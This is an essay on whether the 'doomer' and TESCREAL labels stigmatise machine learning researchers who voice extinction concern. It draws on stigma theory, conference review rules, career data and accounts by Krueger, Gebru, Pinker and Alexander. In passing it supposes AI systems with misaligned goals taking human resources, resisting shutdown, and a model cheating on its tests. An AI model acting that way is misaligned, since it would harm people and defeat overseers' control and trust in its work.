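# Stigma of the "doomer" label in academic machine learning

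## Extinction concern, stigma and academic careers: the background

Extinction concern is the view that advanced AI could plausibly kill all humans or permanently disempower them. Some machine learning researchers who hold this view say that voicing it damages an academic career. They say that colleagues mock or avoid people with the concern, sometimes calling them "doomers", and that younger researchers learn to keep quiet. Others in the field respond that most researchers simply disagree with the concern. It is hard to find out whether a reputation for extinction concern harms an academic's career, because rejected applicants don't see the reason for the decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them without that reputation.

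Concern about extinction starts from the aim of several AI companies to build systems that surpass people at almost every task. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila, told Canadian parliamentarians that developers can instil goals in such systems only approximately, and that a system whose goals are slightly off might take the resources people need to survive. Even if the companies do not lose control quickly, he expects AI to displace people from work and then from political decisions. Hundreds of AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a 2023 statement initiated by Krueger that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

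Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one tend to see future AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while people in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so quite a few must have agreed with both. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and catastrophic risks include outcomes short of extinction. Even so, the overlap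 suggests that many experts hold views between the two extremes.

Extinction concern is also distinct from AI safety, which is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. An engineer who studies why a driving system misreads road signs in fog, for example, may find talk of extinction absurd. Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and they often criticise the focus on extinction. Two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Safety and ethics overlap in practice. NeurIPS (2026), which runs one of the three leading machine learning conferences, asks authors in a single code of ethics to consider serious accidents as well as discrimination and surveillance. A colleague who assumes that safety research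 is about extinction can therefore attribute that concern to someone who never held it.

### The parts of a stigma

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described a stigma as a deeply discrediting attribute, but stressed that it depends on the relationship between the attribute and a stereotype. One of his examples is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library in case anyone he knew saw him, which a middle-class boy would have had no reason to do. If extinction concern discredits anyone, the effect presumably also depends on the setting. The concern might embarrass a candidate in a department of optimisation theorists but be close to a job requirement at an organisation that works to prevent loss of control over AI.

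*Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) breaks stigma into components that an investigator can look for separately. First, people pick out a difference and label it. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "attribute" because a label may be wrong. This matters for a word like "doomer", which people apply to both those who think extinction is possible and those who think it is nearly certain.

The label then has to connect the person to a stereotype, a set of undesirable traits. Link and Phelan illustrate this with a 1987 experiment by Link and colleagues. Respondents read a description of a person, who was identified to a random half as a former mental patient and to the other half as a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed that mental patients are dangerous rejected the person described as a former mental patient. That belief made no difference when the person was described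 as a former back-pain patient. The same design would work for academic judgements, with evaluators shown files that differ in only one line.

The next component of stigma is the separation of "us" from "them", which Link and Phelan find reflected in grammar. People say that someone *has* cancer but that someone *is* a schizophrenic. "Doomer", like "schizophrenic", is a noun for the person. Status loss and discrimination come after separation, meaning a lower place in the hierarchy and worse outcomes in jobs, income or standing.

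On Link and Phelan's account, none of this amounts to stigma unless the people doing the labelling have power. Link and Phelan imagine psychiatric patients who call certain clinicians "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. Every other component of stigma is present, but the clinicians lose nothing because the patients control nothing that the clinicians need. Graduate students can also joke about a Turing Award winner's fears without harming the winner, whereas a hiring committee that makes the same jokes about an applicant can deny that person a job.

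Disagreement alone does not meet the definition of stigma, because it does not attach a bad trait to anybody. A professor can read the case that AI could cause extinction, find it weak and say so without stigmatizing anyone, but marking down an unrelated theorem because of who proved it would be stigma. Many cases are harder to classify because academics are supposed to judge each other's ideas. Epilepsy has no bearing on whether a proof is correct, but a committee may reasonably treat a candidate's choice of research problems as evidence of scientific judgement. Someone who thinks extinction research is bad science will call a low score an honest assessment, while the researcher who receives it may call it a penalty.

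Researchers' own accounts can understate or overstate how much stigma has harmed their careers. Link and Phelan describe research on small groups of strangers in which status differences such as race and gender affected who spoke, who was interrupted and whose ideas the group accepted. The outcomes were unequal, although participants would have struggled to name any single event that caused them. A researcher may therefore have been harmed by stigma without being able to point to an incident. Goffman observed that people with a stigma are also likely to use it as an excuse for failures that had other causes. A researcher may be tempted, for example, to blame a controversial opinion for the failure of a weak paper.

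### Enacted penalties, anticipated penalties and stigma by association

An enacted penalty is worse treatment that actually happened because of the label. It can be subtle. *Experiences with stigmatization among transgender individuals after transition*, a Dutch interview study, counts avoidance and exclusion as enacted stigma, along with verbal abuse and violence. In machine learning, a clear case would be a search committee that ranked a candidate lower after finding their essay on extinction. The hardest part to prove is that the label caused the lower ranking, since the committee may also have preferred someone else's papers.

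An anticipated penalty is worse treatment that a person expects and acts to avoid, whether or not it would have happened. Krueger testified that for most of his time in machine learning, extinction was "a taboo topic" and "researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it". He named nobody who had lost a job or a paper. He also said that he has raised the subject at every chance for more than a decade, and he is now a professor. His career shows that speaking up does not always lead to exclusion, but it doesn't show how much it hurt him or how many others left.

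Psychologists measure anticipated stigma by asking people what treatment they expect. *Examining Effects of Anticipated Stigma, Centrality, Salience, Internalization, and Outness* describes a 15-item scale for people who conceal an identity. They rate how likely each kind of bad treatment would be if others knew, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The items include people acting as if the respondent were not smart, and friends keeping away. The scale measures only what respondents expect, so finding out how others actually behave requires a separate study.

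People can fear stigma more often than they encounter it. In *Felt and enacted stigma in elderly persons with epilepsy*, Sleeth, Drake and colleagues interviewed 57 older adults and found that they reported felt stigma, which is similar to anticipated stigma, more often than enacted stigma. Over 70% had experienced it. After a stigmatising event, they usually told fewer relatives and friends about their epilepsy. Epilepsy is an illness rather than an opinion, so the percentages do not transfer to computer scientists. But two explanations for the gap between feared and actual treatment would apply to them as well. People may overestimate the danger, or they may hide so well that they rarely face it.

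Stigma by association, which Goffman called courtesy stigma, is a penalty for working with, citing or taking money from stigmatised people. Even fairly trivial contact seems to produce it. *Dual Psychological Processes Underlying Public Stigma and the Implications for Reducing Stigma* describes an experiment in which participants watched a man in a job interview and thought less of his qualifications when he sat beside an obese woman. A comparable case in machine learning would be a student who works on ordinary software reliability and has no view about extinction, but loses a colleague's respect because the student's grant came from a foundation known for funding work on extinction risk.

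### How a machine learning career is made

A doctoral student in machine learning works under an adviser who steers the choice of topic, often pays the student out of research grants, and later writes the most important recommendation letter. The student's record is mainly conference papers, since the field treats its top conferences the way other sciences treat their top journals. The three most important conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

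Major machine learning conferences reject most submissions. ICML 2026 accepted 6,552 of 24,661 main-track submissions, about 27%. ICLR accepted almost the same share, 5,343 of 19,809, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. One rejected paper on extinction risk is therefore not evidence of prejudice.

ICML and NeurIPS use double-blind review, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICML tells authors to leave out acknowledgements, grant numbers and links to public code. NeurIPS collects a funding statement only for the final version of accepted papers, so a reviewer who distrusts a funder normally cannot tell which papers it funded. These rules should prevent a good deal of stigma by association.

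Reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS are not told who wrote a paper, but they may find out, because both conferences let authors post the same paper publicly under their names before or during review. Reviewers must not look for it, but ICML concedes that it cannot enforce this rule and that a reviewer may have come across the paper legitimately. Reviewers can also see that a paper is about AI systems escaping human control, though not whether its author expects them to. ICML also accepts position papers, which argue openly for a viewpoint. NeurIPS warns its area chairs, who supervise the reviewers and recommend decisions, that papers on unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment. It gives no examples, so the warning is a reason to suspect that this happens to papers about extinction, but does not show that it does.

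Outside the conferences, evaluators usually judge a named person.

| Stage | Who judges | What they can know of the candidate's views |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral admission and supervision | The adviser | The application essay, then years of conversation |
| Conference review | Reviewers and an area chair | The paper's subject and argument; the author's name only through a leak or a guess |
| Recommendation letters | The adviser and senior collaborators | Most of what the candidate has said at work |
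| Faculty search | A committee, then the department | Papers, research statement, interviews and anything a web search turns up |
| Grants | Expert reviewers and the funder's staff | Usually the applicant's name and record, and always the proposal's purpose |
| Tenure | The department, outside letter writers and the university | The whole public record |
| Industry hiring | Managers and researchers at the company | Papers, interviews and public statements |

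Of these stages, a label could probably have the most effect, and leave the least trace, in the recommendation letter. Letters are usually confidential, the writer knows the candidate well, and one lukewarm sentence can be enough to get an application rejected. Link and Phelan point out that employers who hire on acquaintances' recommendations favour the people those acquaintances happen to know, which excludes others even when no one bears them ill will. Similarly, a student whose whole circle works on extinction risk may not have a letter from anyone the committee has heard of.

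Many new AI PhDs never face a faculty hiring committee. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of people with new AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023. Industry's pull has weakened a little since its peak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, with all of the growth going to academia. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a summary of that report, gives industry's share as 62.75% in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. This makes it harder to infer a penalty from the absence of openly concerned professors. A department may have none because it turned them away or because companies outbid it for them.

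### Why juniors are more exposed

Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause, so it protects professors who worry that AI could cause human extinction from the largest penalty, losing their jobs. They can still lose grants, students and their colleagues' respect. Their rank also doesn't protect them in blind review, where ICML requires reviewers to have only the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two papers as a primary author.

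Whether a doctoral student or postdoc gets an academic career may depend on two or three letter writers and a handful of search committees, and a short publication list gives them less to weigh against a bad impression. The market also lets departments be choosy. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), the supply of new doctorates largely keeps pace with demand for research faculty at leading universities, and the unmet demand is at teaching-intensive universities and in national security jobs. In the sample of departments that the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows over time, the number of tenure-track assistant professors fell by 6.6%, while the association counted a record 1,351 new computer science doctorates. Promotions and departures can also shrink the junior ranks, so the fall is at best a rough sign that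 openings are scarce. Still, a committee with several good candidates loses little by rejecting one for a slight reason.

Junior researchers, unlike their seniors, can usually still hide their concern about extinction. Goffman distinguished the discredited, whose difference others already know about, from the discreditable, whose difference would count against them if it came out. A professor who signed the 2023 statement is in the first group. A student who has published only on optimisation is in the second, and can wait until after a faculty offer or tenure to disclose the concern. If most such students wait, there will be few rejected candidates to count, even if the penalty is real.

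## How "doomer" and TESCREAL are used and disputed

A student may hide a concern about extinction to avoid being called a "doomer", a word older than the debate about AI. In the 2000s, members of online groups about peak oil used it for people who expected industrial society to collapse once oil ran short. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a young man who has given up on the future, one of several cartoon characters whose names rhyme with "boomer". In arguments about climate change, the word usually means someone who thinks it is too late to prevent disaster.

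The word "doomer" had entered discussions of AI by 2022. That June, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. People who discussed such arguments online were soon debating whether to stop using the word. After ChatGPT made AI a mainstream subject, critics outside those forums began using it too. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 public event, Émile Torres names Yudkowsky as maybe the best example of an AI doomer.

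"Doomer" mostly lost its sense of hopelessness as it moved to AI. Yudkowsky expects disaster but still wants governments to prevent it, and he argues for an indefinite pause in AI research, as the writer Ozy Brennan notes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Few people think that extinction is inevitable and that nobody should try to stop it. But someone who knows the word from climate politics could easily assume that a researcher working on prevention holds that view.

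### One name for very different estimates

People use "doomer" for the signatories of the 2023 statement, who think extinction is plausible enough to justify precautions, and for Yudkowsky, who thinks it is highly probable, and Yampolskiy, who thinks it is nearly certain.

Colleagues may call a researcher a "doomer" for putting the chance of human extinction at 5% or at 95%, though the researcher at 5% is much closer to someone who says zero than to the one at 95%. Someone at 5% might go on training large models while asking for more safety tests, whereas someone at 95% would probably want the training to stop. A committee member who hears only the label cannot tell which view a candidate holds, and may guess too high because the most extreme estimates get the most attention.

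The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander is a real example from the middle of the range. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the higher figure in a post explaining why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks such scenarios far-fetched, considers it a forecast of doomsday. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a one-in-three chance that everyone dies is alarming, but survival is still twice as likely.

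Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed more exact names, though none has caught on. He would call people below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80% "AGI-grim". The two researchers in the example would then be AGI-wary and AGI-grim.

### The TESCREAL paper

"Doomer" refers to a prediction, and TESCREAL to the ideologies that supposedly lie behind it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the longtermist movement, set out the concept in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said the acronym shortened their drafts, because they kept having to list several ideologies after each person's name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian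 movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | An organised form of transhumanism from the early 1990s, with hopes of settling space and creating posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
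| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better; the name of a community that Yudkowsky founded |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

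Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics by way of transhumanism. First-wave eugenics, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to change populations by influencing who had children. Second-wave eugenics followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which promised to alter people in a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two, since its name comes from a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

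*The TESCREAL Bundle*, human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists four properties that Gebru and Torres say the ideologies share. First, they have this common ancestry, and many people belong to several of the communities at once. Second, their adherents expect either a utopia or an apocalypse. Third, Gebru and Torres find discriminatory attitudes throughout these communities, along with a preoccupation with IQ that they trace to the early eugenicists. Fourth, the ideologies have great influence, partly because a few very rich supporters have given tens of billions of dollars.

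On DAIR's project page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". In their view, the desire for a superior being has led companies to build systems that are supposed to do anything. They say these systems are unsafe because engineers cannot design proper tests for a system with no defined use. The systems also need enormous amounts of data and energy, and the harm falls mostly on marginalised groups. They argue that talk of existential risk lets the same companies present themselves as guardians of humanity and avoid blame for harm they have already done. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose instead.

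Torres places doomers in the TESCREAL bundle alongside accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. In Torres's account, both groups share a vision of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that vision is realized. By this reasoning, a person who wants AGI stopped would belong to the same movement as the people building it.

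Other academics have since applied the argument to safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, cites Gebru and Torres for the claim that the AI safety movement's intellectual roots are connected to second-wave eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some ethics researchers believe these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This charge is more personal for a doctoral student in alignment than the claim that eugenics shaped the ambitions of AI companies, because the student's topic alone would be enough to link them to racism.

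### Objections to TESCREAL and the replies

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that Gebru and Torres rely on guilt by association. The blogger argues that this method could discredit anything, since anyone can invent a category that contains the target and several bad things, as people do when they smear moderate Muslims by grouping them with extremists.

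Gebru and Torres can reply that their grouping is not arbitrary. Torres points to the overlap in people and institutions, such as the years when Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This overlap supports using the acronym to describe the history of a community, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky do fit most of its labels. It does not justify applying the acronym to a machine learning researcher who has never read either of them and became worried after watching a model cheat on its tests.

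Brennan similarly complains that TESCREAL lumps together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants AI research to pause indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks a delay would lead to the deaths of people whom AI could have saved. Brennan concedes that they share assumptions an outsider would notice, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan says that Torres often treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

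Gebru and Torres qualify their claim in the 2024 paper, writing in a passage Jaiswal quotes that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". This answers Brennan's objection to the paper's own claim, since an ideology can drive an industry without every employee believing in it. But people drop this qualification when they call an individual a "TESCREAList".

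A claim's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off depends on how such systems work, not on what Galton believed. Brennan argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they were asking what motivates the race to build AGI, and origins are relevant to motives. But a reviewer would be mistaken to treat their history as a refutation of the case for extinction risk.

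Some opposition comes from the political left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoc at Vanderbilt University, discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). In an earlier essay they had compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and argued that each ideology has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. The conspiracy comparison seems the weaker point, because Gebru and Torres worked from published writings, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics, and can show that people in these movements know and fund one another without alleging a secret plot.

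### Why critics use the labels

One common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* describes a suspicion among ethics researchers that wealthy people focus on extinction because it is the only AI harm that would reach them as soon as everyone else. At the Truthdig event, Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier, people who worried about superintelligence were on the fringe, many in the field laughed at their warnings, and she could avoid them. In the last few years, she said, they had come to the forefront of AI funding, to the point of "preventing me from doing my job".

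Her account supports the claim that machine learning researchers once ridiculed concern about extinction, and as a critic she has no reason to exaggerate the ridicule. But it also suggests that power has since shifted. If people worried about extinction now control much of the money, a critic who calls them doomers is more like Link and Phelan's patients joking about "pill pushers" than like an employer rejecting an applicant. The label can still harm a student, because a foundation's wealth does not protect someone whose own department dislikes the foundation.

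Critics also say that the warnings, even sincere ones, advertise the companies' products, since a product that could kill everyone must be very powerful. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, make this argument most fully in *The AI Con*, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and ultimately beneficial if people handle it well.

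The description fits executives who warn about extinction while building larger models. It fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he would not campaign for an indefinite pause in something he thought inevitable. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as concerned. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products, but it does not show whether they profit from it now.

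Bender and Hanna also call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. A reviewer who agrees would give a paper about extinction a low score for ordinary scholarly reasons, whatever they thought of its author.

The coin metaphor and the charge of thin evidence both reappear in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list that two scholars and a journalist published on 17 September (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). They wrote it for readers whose friends and relatives were anxious about an AI apocalypse. They describe policymakers as falling for "the narrative of Big Tech", and they openly defend mockery as a method, recommending episodes of their podcast that "apply ridicule as praxis" to AGI. Their targets are mostly companies and public figures such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hosted a panel on existential risk. They do not propose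 treating students or job applicants differently, but a student worried about extinction who read the list might still hesitate to ask a professor who shares its views for a recommendation letter.

### The case against "doomer"

One argument against the word "doomer" applies however likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 30% in January may read a good counterargument and lower it to 10% by June. But the word turns the estimate into an identity, so other doomers can see the change as disloyalty and critics can see it as an admission of foolishness. The word also encourages people to sort a speaker into a camp before hearing the argument.

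Outsiders seem to use "doomer" more than the people it describes do. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from an article for *MIT Technology Review*, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton and Bengio. It says many in the group would rather call themselves AI safety advocates, but it still uses "doomer" throughout, without hostility. The word survives because it is short and readers recognise it. "AI pessimist" is more neutral but suggests that the person expects the worst, which is untrue of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

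The most direct testimony that the "doomer" label lowers a person's status is about industry and politics. In June 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed the journalist Jasmine Sun for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages work on AI risk. The interview's summary calls "doomer" Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Sun said that accelerationists had made it almost a slur for people who would supposedly have kept everyone on the farm and blocked the Industrial Revolution. She thinks this matters mainly because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and impressionable young people may choose to make models more capable rather than safer if caution looks uncool.

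Sun also said that "doomer" had been an extremely effective insult in Washington. Obsolete gives an example from 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks was trying to win an argument about regulation, and the word let him treat everyone who wanted regulation as having made the same failed prediction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who warns about loss of control, told the interviewer that the case "isn't about imminence".

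None of this is direct evidence of how computer science departments behave. Sun relied on parties, conferences and off-the-record conversations with researchers at AI companies, and she did not count how many people had changed their plans. The interview summary suggests that technical safety work is fairly well insulated from the label, partly because pioneers like Hinton have raised the alarm. The same might be true in universities, where Hinton's opinion also carries weight. The evidence from academia is mostly published argument, such as the TESCREAL papers and the writing of Bender and Hanna, along with personal accounts like Krueger's. It shows that some academics use these labels in public, but not how often they use them when judging colleagues.

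### The dispute of autumn 2026

The most prominent recent dispute over the label also involved an academic, Pinker. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, writing that Pinker had done enough calling people like Alexander "paranoid and preposterous". Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

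Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined the debate, apologised for any unintended offence and denied calling Alexander names. He stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", but rightly distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. Calling a scenario preposterous is not stigma under Link and Phelan's definition, and in that sentence, at least, Pinker used "doomer" to describe scenarios rather than people. But Alexander helped to write one of the scenarios, *AI 2027*, so the word also describes him by implication. The personal remarks that Alexander listed would be a clearer case of stereotyping if Pinker did endorse them.

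Alexander (2026) also attacked Pinker personally. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and said that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. The substantive argument was mostly about intelligence. Pinker objected that the doomer scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that Pinker had doubted in 2022 and 2023 that larger models would overcome simple failures of reasoning, and that they had since done so.

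In his long reply of 23 November, Pinker separated AI safety from AI doom. If the distinction caught on, it could protect the many safety researchers who have no view about extinction. It would do less for those who study how to keep control of AI systems because they think losing it could be fatal. Writing in the voice of Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Hollis Robbins pointed out that both men think AI is dangerous and would regulate it without banning it. They disagree about whether figures like 25%, which Pinker had called "moods with decimal points", mean anything.

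Pinker is a psychologist and Alexander works outside universities, so neither has much influence over the other's career. Younger machine learning researchers could still learn from their quarrel that a famous Harvard professor will call extinction scenarios preposterous in print, and that a popular blogger will attack his honour for it.

### Does the label reduce a speaker's credibility?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an audience trusts a speaker less after hearing that the speaker is a doomer. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured how people's estimates of existential risk changed after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was 70%, assuming AI development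 continues unimpeded. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

These results suggest that Soares could persuade newcomers despite holding a position central to what people call doomerism. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the investigators was promoting his own book. The experts are closer to the people who judge academic careers, but their reaction might reflect distrust of the speaker, better knowledge of the counterarguments, or chance in a small group. To isolate the label's effect, an experimenter would have to give every audience the same talk and vary only whether the introduction called the speaker an AI safety researcher or a doomer.

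## How colleagues treat researchers who voice extinction concern

David Krueger has given the fullest account of being an open "doomer" in machine learning. In 2013 he joined the University of Montreal for a master's degree in deep learning, which only a handful of groups then studied. He already worried about extinction and hoped the experts could tell him why they did not. He thought they might have good reasons, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have considered the question. He told Henri Mattila, for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that a few did look forward to being replaced, most had never considered the question, and nobody had good counterarguments.

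### Krueger in Montreal

Krueger kept quiet at first because he did not know how people would react. He remembers the subject first coming up over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen once there was superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and that what came after was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy, probably in part because of how he put it. He tried to explain that such a system would want to spread through the universe and could turn the earth's matter, including people, into something more useful to it. He does not think he convinced anyone, though he says his memory of the conversation is patchy.

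The subject became harder to avoid after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Newspapers ran simplified versions of Bostrom's argument that machines might far surpass people and then wipe them out. Krueger says this annoyed virtually every AI researcher, because they saw it as ignorant speculation. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people were reading too much science fiction. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the concern down, then posted the interview to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.

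Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely, and that the research priorities accompanying the letter lacked urgency. He wanted researchers to refocus on the risks of advanced AI. He thought political change mattered even more, because competition would push countries and companies to use powerful systems regardless of the long-term danger. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, and by the end everyone in the group knew Krueger's views.

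Bengio did not avoid Krueger, his master's student, but wrote eleven emails arguing with him, and Krueger reports nothing from Bengio beyond disagreement. In person, Bengio pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent, which Krueger gives as an example of how poor the counterarguments were. It was a fair reply to anyone who thought size alone produces intelligence, but it left open what a large and well-designed machine might do. Other members of the group wrote the other 34 replies, and Krueger does not report which side they took.

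He remembers the wider reaction as much harsher. He says that in the early years virtually everyone he talked to about extinction mocked him openly, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. He wrote this more than a decade later, while running Evitable, an organisation that campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, so he has a reason to remember the field as having laughed at him and been wrong. In his own email, the only document he reproduces from the time, he wrote more optimistically that the study of risks from very advanced AI was rapidly becoming a reputable scientific field. He was trying to win an argument with his colleagues, though, and may have sounded more confident than he felt. Gebru also remembers laughter in the field, which supports his account of the mockery.

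### From mockery to polite disinterest

Krueger says open hostility had become less common by 2016. That year, researchers from Google and other institutions published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents that any engineer could accept as plausible, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it to be careful. A top machine learning conference also hosted its first workshop on AI safety. Both gave the subject some legitimacy, and Krueger found that other researchers began to respect it as much as any other topic.

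The new politeness puzzled Krueger. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would call that cool and mention their own speciality, such as computer vision. When he asked whether they worried about AI killing everyone, they usually said they mostly thought about their own research. He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing his beliefs.

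Krueger could be right about this, but conference small talk is like that on most subjects. People who find an idea far-fetched but don't want an argument will say something pleasant and move on. Many researchers at the time also thought it acceptable to work on speculative problems, even ones they considered a waste of effort. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio had softened by then. He thought the concern was valid and that a few people should probably study it, but that other problems were more pressing. A student could work on extinction risk without anyone objecting and still struggle to interest a potential adviser.

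These memories are compatible with Krueger's testimony in Canada, even though the long taboo he described covers the polite years as well as the hostile ones, because a subject can be taboo even where nobody is rude about it. But he did not tell the committee when researchers had feared for their careers, or what they thought would happen to them. If the fear outlasted the mockery, some of them may have been guarding against a reaction that had already become rarer.

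Krueger attributes the next change to large language models, which he thinks showed the whole field that problems safety researchers had studied for years were real and had practical consequences. He told the committee he had seen more researchers become concerned over time. By October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton was one of 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). So many signatures make it hard to call extinction a taboo topic today, at least among scientists secure enough to sign.

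### Russell, Bengio and Hinton

Krueger was a student when colleagues laughed at him, but Stuart Russell was already a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell raised the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, and the following April he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Krueger thinks this should have ended the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried. Instead, he says, deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", their name for methods older than machine learning.

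This account comes from Krueger rather than Russell, and Krueger's memory of the period is imperfect. He first implied that Russell started speaking out after Bostrom's book appeared, then corrected himself. If the account is accurate, Russell lost some authority among deep learning researchers, although he kept his chair. It is less clear that his concern about extinction was the reason. Researchers who had just watched neural networks beat older methods might have ignored his views on any question about neural networks.

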